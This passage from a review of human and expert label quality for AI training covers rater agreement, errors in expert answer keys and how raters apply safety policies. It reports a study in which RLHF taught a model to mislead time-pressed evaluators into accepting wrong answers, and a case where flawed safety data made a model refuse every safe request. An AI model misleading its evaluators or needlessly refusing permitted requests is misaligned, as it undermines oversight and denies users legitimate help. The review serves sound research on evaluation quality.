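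The wider spread of quality in the VERA-MH conversations also raised alpha. If 90% of ratings had been in one category and 10% in another, the same 83% agreement between pairs would have given an alpha of only about 0.06. Some of the gap between 0.147 and 0.77 therefore comes from the chatbots being rated, not from the raters or their instructions.

The effect of whole conversations is unclear. They gave clinicians more information about the user, which should help, but also more chances to miss something.

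The clinicians' shared employer may also have contributed to their agreement. All six worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed VERA-MH, and may have learned the same rules about handling risk there, as Bentley and colleagues, who also work for the company, acknowledge. But four language models using the same form agreed with the clinicians' majority rating with an alpha of 0.77 to 0.82, which suggests that the form contained much of the necessary guidance and that company culture wasn't essential. Shared training may still have helped, since the clinicians received feedback after each batch of 30 conversations.

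The two results make it plausible that specific written criteria help experts agree, but they don't prove it, because almost everything else changed too. A direct test would have one group of clinicians rate the same answers with both rubrics. Even then, higher agreement wouldn't show that the rubric captured what its writers meant.

### Physicians checking fixed criteria

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is a set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written criteria for judging the answers. Physicians also marked whether individual answers met 34 general criteria, on matters such as emergency referrals and asking for missing information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed about 61,000 of these marks from 186 physicians.

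Physicians who checked the same answer against the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and nearly all cases had just two physicians. Because 77% of all marks were "met", chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, which puts kappa a little under 0.4. Specific yes-or-no criteria evidently don't guarantee the agreement that Bentley and colleagues found.

Two other papers measure agreement with the F1 score. For a given label, this is the number of items on which both physicians used it, divided by the average number of times each used it. Averaging the scores for "met" and "not met" gives both labels equal weight, even if one is rare. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 0.681 between physicians on a sample of 3,000 HealthBench items.

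*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and had two physicians check each answer. On 911 shared items, the physicians reached a higher average F1 than HealthBench's, at 0.756, and a kappa of 0.51, but their raw agreement was slightly lower, at 75.6%. The figures imply that about half of the Japanese marks were "met", compared with 77% in HealthBench, and this more even split accounts for the better scores. The Japanese physicians had also reviewed the wording of the criteria in the same session, which should have made agreement easier.

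Unlike the three psychiatrists, HealthBench's physicians didn't differ much in overall strictness. Differences in strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their marks, perhaps because a yes-or-no question leaves less room for personal standards than a five-point scale. The criterion they were checking explained another 15.8%. The remaining 82% includes both disagreement over particular cases and real differences between answers that both physicians noticed, though Borgohain and Mariathas treat it all as disagreement. A rough calculation from the 22.5% figure suggests that disagreement makes up about 60% of the total variation.

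Their most useful finding concerns the kind of uncertainty in each conversation, which a separate group of physicians had classified:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases where physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Medicine has no settled answer | 13.4% |
| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed no more than usual when the medicine itself was uncertain, presumably because they could agree that an answer should admit the uncertainty. They disagreed about twice as often when they lacked information about the patient or the request. The analysis apparently didn't compare the same criteria across the three groups, so differences in the criteria may explain some of this gap. The type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying the missing facts would probably not resolve most disagreements.

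### Other professions

Experts in other fields agree almost perfectly on some questions and much less on others. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, domain experts gave the same pass-or-fail verdict 99.8% of the time. The researchers had filtered the criteria beforehand to focus on factual, quantitative and structural requirements, such as whether a figure is correct, and this left out most of what experts argue about.

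Agreement is much lower when experts judge a whole piece of work. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, people from the relevant occupation compared work by humans and AI models without knowing who had produced it. They averaged more than an hour per comparison and agreed 71% of the time, close to the 73% agreement among OpenAI's researchers when they compared short summaries of Reddit posts. The 71% combines many kinds of work, so we can't tell from it whether programmers, for example, agree more than lawyers do. Creative writing graduates who compared literary passages for Chakrabarty and colleagues had a kappa of 0.41.

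Lawyers seem to agree well when a rubric breaks a case into separate issues. Two lawyers used such a rubric in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), which describes their agreement as excellent. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators scored AI-written summaries of legal issues from 1 to 5 and gave identical scores 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the criterion. But most summaries got the same high score, so even careless annotators would often have agreed.

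In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong and Lertprasertphakorn, 2026), three examiners with Bar Council training graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam, using the official grading rules and a model answer. Their marks were close on the ten answers where the rules covered everything they needed to decide. The rules didn't cover how to grade the other five, which reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive statute. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

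Averaging agreement across all 15 answers would have hidden this pattern. It would also have hidden that most of the 26 language models that graded the same answers agreed with the two more generous examiners. A developer who picked the model that best matched the panel would adopt the majority's view on an unsettled question.

### Professional differences and unclear questions

Jafari and colleagues argue that disagreements like those among their three psychiatrists are professional differences worth preserving. All three had trained for the task and could defend their standards, and the researchers doubt that more discussion would produce agreement without pressuring someone to give up a reasonable view. Averaging the scores would also lose information. If psychiatrist A gives an answer a 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C gives it a 2, the average is 3, which the rubric reserves for answers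 that have a partial disclaimer but are still a little too directive, a judgment neither psychiatrist made. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their approach beforehand, that developers keep labels from different approaches separate, and that strong disagreement lead to more cautious model behavior or human review.

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different field, suggesting that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. Nine experts in language technology and IT scored AI-generated business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. The researchers then tried to make a small language model imitate each expert by editing its internal weights. Adding the expert's own written criteria to the background information made the imitation worse for seven of the nine experts and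 better for only one. However, the method may have made poor use of the added text. The experts also wrote their criteria after scoring, so these may not have been the criteria they used. The paper doesn't report how often the experts agreed with one another.

The other explanation is that the question was unclear. The boundaries scale gives this some support, because each score combines two criteria. An answer scores 2 if it has no disclaimer and strays into diagnosis or treatment, and 4 if it states the chatbot's role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. An answer that recommends a doctor and avoids diagnosis, but never mentions being an AI, fits neither description. Rater A seems to have scored such answers on their advice, and Rater C on the missing disclaimer. The Thai examiners similarly split over a gap in their rules, and HealthBench's physicians disagreed more when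 they lacked information. Rater B said in the interview that each psychiatrist had to imagine who was receiving the answer, and that they may have imagined different people.

The interviews are weaker evidence of deep professional differences than they first appear. They took place after the scoring, and people can give sincere reasons for choices they never made, as many of Wu's participants did. Only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, so the study can't separate the effect of an outlook from that of individual habit. C's scores also don't fit the paper's account neatly, because it presents C as the strictest psychiatrist, yet C saw the least harm.

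Both explanations could apply to the same answer. A and C would almost certainly agree on whether an answer says it comes from an AI, but they disagree about whether it should. A clearer scale would reveal that disagreement but not resolve it. If a developer has a safety policy, the people who write it need to decide whether answers should say this and put the decision in the policy, because collecting more expert labels will only show how many experts hold each view. If the developer wants to know the range of clinical opinion, it should keep the two sets of labels separate.

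Some disagreement between experts may arise because individual experts are inconsistent, rather than from principled differences or unclear questions. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. When Lin and colleagues had experts score some proposals again after about three months, 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, 37.5% were a point higher and 25% were a point lower. They don't report the number of scores, and the percentages would fit a sample as small as eight. The psychiatrists scored each answer only once, and no HealthBench physician checked the same case twice, so neither dataset can show how much disagreement would remain if each expert were perfectly consistent.

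## Error rates when the right answer can be checked

When researchers can establish the right answer to a question independently, they can count raters' errors, whereas agreement rates don't show which of two raters is wrong. For example, researchers can run tests on a program, and they can usually settle a question in chemistry from published research.

### Experts and non-experts on the same hard questions

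GPQA is a 2023 benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists wrote in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% of them correctly. Highly skilled non-experts answered 34% correctly, although they had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

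If everyone who didn't know an answer guessed at random, the experts knew the answer to about 53% of the questions and the non-experts to about 12%. The gap is large partly because the writers wanted questions that a web search couldn't answer. Most requests to a chatbot are much less specialized than these questions.

The experts still got a third of the questions wrong, though their accuracy rises to 74% after excluding questions they later identified as flawed. GPQA Diamond, a subset that developers often use to test models, keeps only the 198 questions that two experts both answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This selection guarantees that experts do well and non-experts badly, so the subset can't be used to compare the two groups.

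### Mistakes in expert-written answer keys

Experts' answers often serve as gold labels, so researchers have also checked how often those answers are wrong. The most heavily audited set is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which has 2,500 questions collected from specialists around the world. Other experts reviewed the questions, but they did not have to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes.

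| Who checked | Questions | Share with a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | All subjects | 15.4% (experts disagreed with the answer) |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | About 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough |
| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | About 29% (wrong or misleading) |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 physics questions | 16% (wrong or physically impossible) |

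FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientists, used both human reviewers and AI analysis of published research in its audit, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The physics figure comes from *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which reports 16 bad answers found during preparation for a different experiment. Because there were so few questions, the 95% interval is wide, from about 10% to 25%.

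Phan and colleagues probably raised these error rates by rejecting questions that leading models answered correctly. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong answer in the key, and that models can solve 80% of the rest. Only 190 of the 950 sound questions survive, but nearly all of the 50 faulty ones do, because a model that gives the true answer to a faulty question is marked wrong. The error rate rises from 5% to about 21%. Rates this high are therefore unlikely to be typical of expert labels.

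In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba tried to repair the whole set. Outside experts checked each question, the team compared the answer key with repeated attempts by several models, and its own experts made the final decision. The team approved 668 questions as written, revised 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. The revised questions include some where only the accompanying explanation needed fixing, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers.

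The models' scores allow a better estimate of the share of text-only questions that were corrected. GPT-5.2's score rose by 38 points on text-only questions with a corrected statement or answer, and by 10 points on all text-only questions. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the corrected ones make up about 10/38, or 26%, of the text-only set. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

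GPT-5.2 got 52% of the corrected questions right, compared with about 40% of the others. This fits the idea that easy questions with wrong answer keys had passed the selection. It could also mean that the corrections are biased toward models' answers, since the auditors used those answers as evidence.

Some corrections are debatable. One was to a question about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece of it. The question was how often drafts would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than 100%, because hardware rounds numbers differently in the two steps, and the corrected answer is exactly 100%. Which is right depends on whether the question is about the algorithm itself or about running it on real computers.

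### How often evaluators accept wrong answers

Raters usually judge answers they didn't write, and a plausible wrong answer can mislead them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens under time pressure. They hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to check a model's answers about passages several thousand words long. Each evaluator saw two possible answers, the model's choice and its argument for that choice, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

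The evaluators judged the model before and after further training that rewarded it for answers people were likely to approve. For the reading task, the researchers tried two versions of this reward, one based on judgments of similar answers and one based on Chatbot Arena votes.

| Task | Time | All decisions that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar answers | 3 minutes | 43%, then 59% | 41%, then 65% |
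| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 3 minutes | 41%, then 48% | 47%, then 70% |
| Programming | 10 minutes | 31%, then 46% | Rose by 18 points |

Random guessing would give a 50% error rate on these tasks. After the model was trained, evaluators' error rate was above 50% in one of the three cases and just below 50% in the other two. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it missed can't explain the increase.

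The programming results also show that evaluators shared many of their errors. Their verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with whether the program worked. If their errors had been independent, the correlation between two evaluators would have been about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49). In a pilot, evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. This may explain the shared errors, since a faulty program that handled the simple cases could pass every evaluator's tests.

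Experienced programmers also struggle to recognize faulty code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, lines of code that check whether a function's result is right. One faulty assertion, meant to check a function that lists the elements two lists share, rejected a correct result if an element appeared twice in the first list. Participants had about five minutes per assertion. They recognized 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

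### Confident tone, length and skipped checks

An answer's tone can affect whether raters notice its errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowdworkers from Prolific checked AI-written news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for several kinds of error. The researchers had told the models to answer cautiously or authoritatively, or had given no instruction about tone. They then checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

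| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in authoritative ones (2.2% against 24.6%). The researchers knew what they were testing, and their figures appear to rest on only 50 to 60 answers per row, but the gap for authoritative answers is too large for the small sample to explain.

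The crowdworkers probably didn't check many facts. They were told to use Wikipedia or Google, but for £0.60 they also had to look for seven kinds of error in each of two answers and give each answer an overall score. Since the median pay came to more than £13 an hour, a typical pair took less than three minutes. In a related experiment without the instructions about tone, crowdworkers agreed fairly well on factual errors (Gwet's AC1 of 0.64), but workers who all skip the same check will also agree that they found nothing wrong.

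Other crowdworkers gave the answers an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. More assertive answers got higher scores (a correlation of 0.68), although some may have deserved them. Longer answers also scored higher, until they became repetitive.

Raters' overall impressions seem to influence their judgments of specific errors. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer the model had written for a different prompt. The workers correctly marked it as irrelevant and also marked it as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

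Explanations can mislead people in a similar way. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, some assertions came with an AI-written comment describing what the assertion checked. These comments did not improve accuracy overall. Programmers were less accurate with inaccurate or incomplete comments than with good ones, and more confident than with no comment (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99).

In the clearest case of skipped verification, Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred answers with broken links, an error they could have found with one click. Bai and colleagues had told them that "lying isn't helpful" and to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. The paper doesn't give a rate for these mistakes.

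Raters also leave parts of the answers unread. For *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data and had three people from Prolific judge each pair, moving the mouse over the words to reveal them. The raters skipped more words toward the end of an answer, especially in the answer they went on to reject. They could easily miss an error in the last paragraph, such as an invented statute.

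Participants re-read something in 54% of cases, most often the answer they eventually chose. Those who agreed with each other re-read more often. Those who disagreed switched between the two answers more often and read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. The most likely reason is that some pairs are harder, which makes people both hesitate and disagree, so telling raters to read faster would not necessarily help.

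De Langis and colleagues measured agreement, not accuracy, so their data can't show whether careful readers made better choices. Agreement barely varied with how much of the text raters read. Pairs who agreed had read 58% of the words, and pairs who disagreed had read 57%. We would expect this if raters tend to skip the same passages.

### How much disagreement comes from errors

Errors explain only part of the disagreement in preference data. Zhang and colleagues examined disputed pairs from MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, and HelpSteer2, where three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5. They counted a pair as disputed if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless every rater called a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were disputed. Agreement, measured by a weighted kappa that penalizes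 opposite preferences more than small differences, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

The researchers read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then classified another 50 pairs from each dataset, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. A pair could have several causes, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
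|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | The prompt has several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
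| Refusals | One answer refuses and the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Invented facts, gibberish and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

In one typical case, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One model wrote 356 words on the factors to consider, and the other wrote 53 words saying that it depends on the person. A labeler could prefer either answer without making a mistake, unless the developer has a rule about length.

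The "errors" row counts mistakes in the answers. Some raters may have missed these mistakes and others may have noticed them but considered them minor, so the row doesn't directly count rater errors. Multiplying the row's shares by the share of pairs in dispute gives 5% to 6% of all pairs in each dataset. If the row's shares come from the 50 pairs that three researchers classified, their 95% intervals are wide, roughly 7% to 26% for MultiPref and 14% to 37% for HelpSteer2.

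For disputed pairs, the table supports Zhang and colleagues' view that errors are the lesser cause of disagreement. However, the researchers inferred the causes by reading the answers and couldn't observe the annotators' reasons. Someone who seems to prefer a longer answer may have missed the false claim in it.

The shares also don't measure how many labels are wrong overall. If all four raters prefer an answer with an invented statute, the pair is left out of the analysis. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that such unanimous errors could be common when the answer sounds confident.

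### Where expertise lowers the error rate

The evidence that experts make fewer errors is strongest on questions that require specialist knowledge. In GPQA, non-experts could search the web and had plenty of time, but did only a little better than chance. Taking a majority vote among them would probably not help much, because specialists wrote the wrong options to be tempting.

On ordinary factual claims, it is hard to separate the effects of expertise and effort. Spotting a mistake in a product description or a how-to guide doesn't require an advanced degree, so Hosking and colleagues, who called their own labels "expert", probably found more errors because they looked more carefully. Similarly, the correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, while individuals given three minutes were wrong at least 40% of the time. Here,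 paying for more time may improve labels as much as paying for credentials.

There is little evidence on code. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), 12 participants compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human ones, and missed the incorrect answers 39% of the time. All of them had tried out some of the code. The researchers found no significant relationship between missing an error and knowing the topic, but the reported percentages are consistent with a sample of only 61 judgments. With so few, the difference could easily have failed to reach significance even if people who knew the topic had missed 30% of the errors and everyone else 50%. Some knowledge of programming is obviously necessary, but it is unclear how much further expertise helps.

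Preferences about length, format and taste have no independently correct answer, so nobody can measure whether experts make fewer errors on them. The audits of Humanity's Last Exam suggest that specialists need time to use their knowledge. The exam's reviewers had the right backgrounds, but the five-minute rule let them approve answers they hadn't fully checked.

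## How closely raters follow a written safety policy

A safety label can be checked only by comparing it with what the policy writers intended. Several steps separate their intention from the stored data. They write a policy, and someone turns it into instructions for raters. A rater reads the instructions and a conversation, then picks a label. A reviewer rechecks some of the labels, and the developer stores one label per item, often after a vote.

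Suppose policy writers want to allow the earlier warning about mixing bleach and ammonia, but not help with making the gas on purpose. If the policy simply forbids "information about making toxic gas", it omits the exception for warnings. If the instructions don't say whether to judge the question or the answer, a rater may mark a good warning unsafe because the user sounded sinister. A reviewer who checks one label in ten will probably miss this error, and if most raters made the same mistake, a majority vote will keep the wrong label.

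### From policy to instructions

Rewriting a long policy as short rules can change its meaning. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to extract safety rules from 17 regulatory sources on AI, including the EU AI Act. Three legal professionals per language compared ten samples with the original text and gave them an average of 4.4 out of 5 for preserving its meaning. In the reviewers' guide, an example of a poor rule only requires protecting user data when possible, although the regulation forbids disclosing personal data without explicit consent, so raters who followed the rule perfectly would miss violations of the regulation.

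Instructions can also leave things out. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes such a gap in an experiment at OpenAI. Some raters who ranked answers to users writing about self-harm favored answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. The researchers attribute this to raters falling back on their own assumptions when instructions are too vague.

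The other gap, which was harder to notice, was in the instructions for safe requests. OpenAI had one policy that sorted requests into categories and another that said whether the model should refuse briefly, decline with empathy, or comply with requests in each category. The raters knew both policies and had labeled similar prompts for months. For each prompt, they got four answers from a model and scored them from 1 to 7, trying to get a wide spread of scores. When the model should refuse, a short, polite refusal earned a 7 and an answer with forbidden content earned a 1. For safe requests, the instructions didn't say how often the four answers should include a needless refusal as an example of a bad answer.

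Only a third of the safe prompts had an example of a refusal as a bad answer. Refusals therefore appeared as good answers three times as often as bad ones, and the trained model refused every safe request in OpenAI's test. The safety data made up only about 1% of the comparisons used to train the reward model.

The fault in that dataset was in which answers the raters had collected. Every label could have been correct, so checking individual labels against the policy would not have revealed the problem. OpenAI discovered it only after training, and fixed it by replacing one of the weaker answers to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50.

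The OpenAI researchers also tried an alternative that needed far fewer human labels. They split the policy into true-or-false statements about an answer, such as whether it apologizes, refuses, or criticizes the user. A language model acted as the grader and estimated the probability that each statement was true, and rules defined which combinations were ideal, tolerable or unacceptable. The researchers then added a weighted sum of these estimates to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. They labeled 518 answers themselves to tune the grader's prompts. The largest model tested as a grader matched their labels on 94% of the statements, and the smallest on 44%.

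The table compares the resulting model with one trained on the repaired human data and one trained without safety data. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it is low if either is low. Researchers on the team judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

| Source of safety training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
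| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human raters | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained on human safety data gave no unsafe answers in this test, but it refused about 15% of safe requests, so its F1 was lower than that of the model without safety training. A developer who worries more about unsafe answers than about needless refusals might still prefer it.

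These scores measure how the models behaved, not how accurate the labels were. The two methods also used the judgments differently, since one used the rule-based scores directly in the final stage of training and the other first trained a reward model on the human ratings. The 97.1 therefore doesn't show that a language model followed the policy more faithfully than the raters did.

The paper makes one direct comparison between human and automatic labels, on how the model should respond to each prompt. The two matched on 85% of the prompts that the automatic system marked as safe to answer, 90% of those it marked for a firm refusal and 96% of those it marked for a gentle refusal. These rates don't show which label was right when the two differed.

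### What raters think they are judging

DICES-350 is a dataset of 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot. Safety experts provided gold labels, and 123 raters each labeled every conversation, producing 43,050 ratings that can be compared with the experts' labels. Raters judged the chatbot's reply, so a polite refusal counted as safe no matter how offensive the user had been.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Apple researchers, uses these labels to infer what each rater was reacting to, instead of relying on raters' own explanations, which can be unreliable.

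The method, which they call an annotator policy model, has four steps:

1. The researchers list concepts that might matter for safety. Some describe content, such as a false factual claim, and others describe conduct, such as the model asking a follow-up question.
2. A small language model marks which concepts appear in each conversation.
3. An algorithm looks for short rules that reproduce one rater's labels. A rule might be "the user makes a false claim and the model changes the subject". A conversation counts as unsafe if it matches any of the rules, and otherwise as safe.
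4. The researchers fit rules to the gold labels in the same way and look for rules that a rater has but the experts lack.

In a test of the method, GPT-4o labeled data twice, once with instructions to treat weapons as safe and once with instructions to treat drugs as safe. The difference showed up in the fitted rules. For five language models, the rules correctly predicted 71% to 83% of the labels they had not been fitted to, so they capture much of a labeler's behavior but not all of it. Rules fitted to a person who labeled only 350 conversations could be less reliable.

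Some human raters marked conversations as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot had responded safely. Others objected when the chatbot deflected or changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Some also treated the chatbot's follow-up questions about a harmful topic as unsafe, presumably because they invite the user to continue.

Oesterling and colleagues say that raters who judged the user's message misunderstood the task. They attribute the other two patterns to gaps in the policy, which didn't clearly specify whether deflecting or asking a question is acceptable. The experts had labeled such replies safe, but a reasonable person could disagree.

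The raters were stricter than the experts in the examples given for all three patterns. This may be partly because the researchers searched for rules that raters had and experts lacked. The patterns are therefore of little use for estimating how often raters fail to flag real violations.

The study also doesn't report an overall error rate, how many raters judged the wrong part of the conversation, how many labels this affected, or how often the majority of the 123 raters matched the gold label. But with so many raters, a mismatch between the majority and the experts would rarely be due to chance. If each rater had a 70% chance of being right and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong about twice in a million conversations. A majority that contradicts the gold label almost certainly means that many raters read the task or the policy in the same way or that the conversation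 misled most of them, though the experts could also be wrong.

### Three sources of disagreement

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three reasons why raters disagree, and recommend a different remedy for each:

| Source | Example from DICES | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Operational failure: the rater misunderstands or misapplies the task | Judging the user's message instead of the reply | Clearer instructions, more training and better quality checks |
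| Policy ambiguity: the wording allows more than one reading | Deflection and follow-up questions | Clarifying the policy |
| Value pluralism: raters have different views of what is harmful | Age groups differ on whether changing the subject is an adequate response to a false claim | Deliberation about whose views the policy should reflect |

Giving raters more training wastes money when the policy doesn't cover the case, and so does rewriting the policy when a rater is looking at the wrong message. Taking a majority vote resolves all three kinds of disagreement in the same way and leaves no record of which one occurred.

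The fitted rules show what raters disagree about but not why. A rater who marks a conversation as unsafe because of the user's message may have misread the instructions, or may have understood them and thought the reply should have been firmer. One could test this by pointing out the relevant instruction and asking for a new label. A rater who had misunderstood would probably change the label, while one who objected to the rule might not. Oesterling and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether revising policies based on their method improves agreement.

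Clarifying an ambiguous policy can also reveal that raters disagree about values, as it would for the psychiatrists who differed over whether a chatbot must say it is an AI.

To study value pluralism, the researchers fitted rules to the majority label within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot responded warmly before asking about Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to mark the response unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which raters with a college degree considered unsafe and those with a high school education or less considered safe. The rule that picked out this case refers to coordinated misinformation and a model refusing to answer, which fits the conversation poorly, so some of the fitted rules may reflect chance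 patterns in the data.

Demographics also predict individual judgments poorly. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people from Prolific rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was. Raters with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings on average, and those who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones. But demographic and psychological traits together explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included, while features of the prompts explained 27%.

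Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding rules from underrepresented groups to the majority's rules, so that the system flags anything any group considers harmful. Because the rules can only mark content as unsafe, each addition would make the system stricter or leave it unchanged. OpenAI's experience suggests that this could cause many needless refusals.

Once a safety policy is final, a rater who understands it but follows their own judgment instead has made an error by the policy's standard, even if that judgment is defensible.

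### Agreement on individual rules

Overall agreement can hide rules that raters find difficult. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement separately for nine rules meant to keep chatbots from encouraging unhealthy attachment. Two people judged whether each of 180 answers broke one particular rule. Overall, they agreed 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73. The table also shows how often Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with a human rater.

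| What the chatbot must not do | Two people agree | Claude and a person agree |
|---|---|---|
| Imply that it is human, for example by saying "we" | 95% | 87.5% |
| Invent personal experiences | 95% | 97.5% |
| Prolong the conversation unnecessarily | 95% | 82.5% |
| Flatter the user | 90% | 70% |
| Claim to have emotions | 85% | 92.5% |
| Offer itself as a substitute for human relationships | 85% | 77.5% |
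| Defer to the user's mistaken claims | 80% | 70% |
| Fail to disclose that it is an AI when the user seems to think it is a person | 80% | 80% |
| Imitate human speech to seem more human | 75% | 82.5% |

The amount of judgment a rule requires does not seem to fully explain how often raters agree on it. It could explain why they agree more about invented experiences, which are easy to spot in the text, than about casual speech, where they must guess whether it is meant to make a chatbot seem human. But raters also agreed 95% of the time on whether an answer unnecessarily prolonged a conversation, which seems to require just as much judgment.

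Each rule had only 20 answers, so the ranking of the rules is unreliable. The lowest rate, 75%, has a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 89%, and the highest, 95%, has one of about 76% to 99%. Even the difference between these two rates could be due to chance.

Agreement on a whole policy is likely to be lower than agreement on a single rule. On average, about three of the nine rules were relevant to each prompt in the benchmark. If two people agree on each rule 87% of the time and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all three about 65% of the time. The researchers also told raters which rule to check, which made the task easier than usual because raters with a long policy have to find the relevant rule first.

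Zhao and colleagues also showed raters the relevant rule, but compared their answers with reference labels. They recruited people from Prolific in 13 language settings and had ten of them judge each item. The results vary more by type of text than by language, and the paper doesn't break them down by rule.

| Type of text | Individual labels that matched the reference |
|---|---|
| Simple requests | 88.1% |
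| Requests disguised as professional inquiries, and harmless versions of them | 82.8% |
| Disguised requests with text added to fool a safety filter | 82.8% |
| Chatbot answers near the boundary of a rule | 72.6% |
| Average | 81.6% |

Raters who had the rule in front of them still disagreed with the reference labels on more than a quarter of borderline answers. Those labels came from language models, not from experts or the people who wrote the regulations. Five models judged each item, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed. Some of the mismatches may therefore be the models' mistakes. The filter probably also removed the most ambiguous items, and keeping them would have lowered the match rate further.

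The majority vote of the ten raters matched the reference on only 82.7% of the borderline answers, counting ties as mismatches. It would have matched on 89% if each rater had independently had a 72.6% chance of matching the reference on every answer. Raters therefore tended to depart from the reference on the same answers, either because they misread the rule in similar ways or because the models had applied it in a way most people wouldn't.

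### How consistent each rater is

A rater can understand a policy and still apply it differently from one item to the next. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied this kind of inconsistency in ratings that Li and colleagues had collected. Those raters used their own values, not a written policy, to score each prompt from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm), and most of the prompts were borderline by design.

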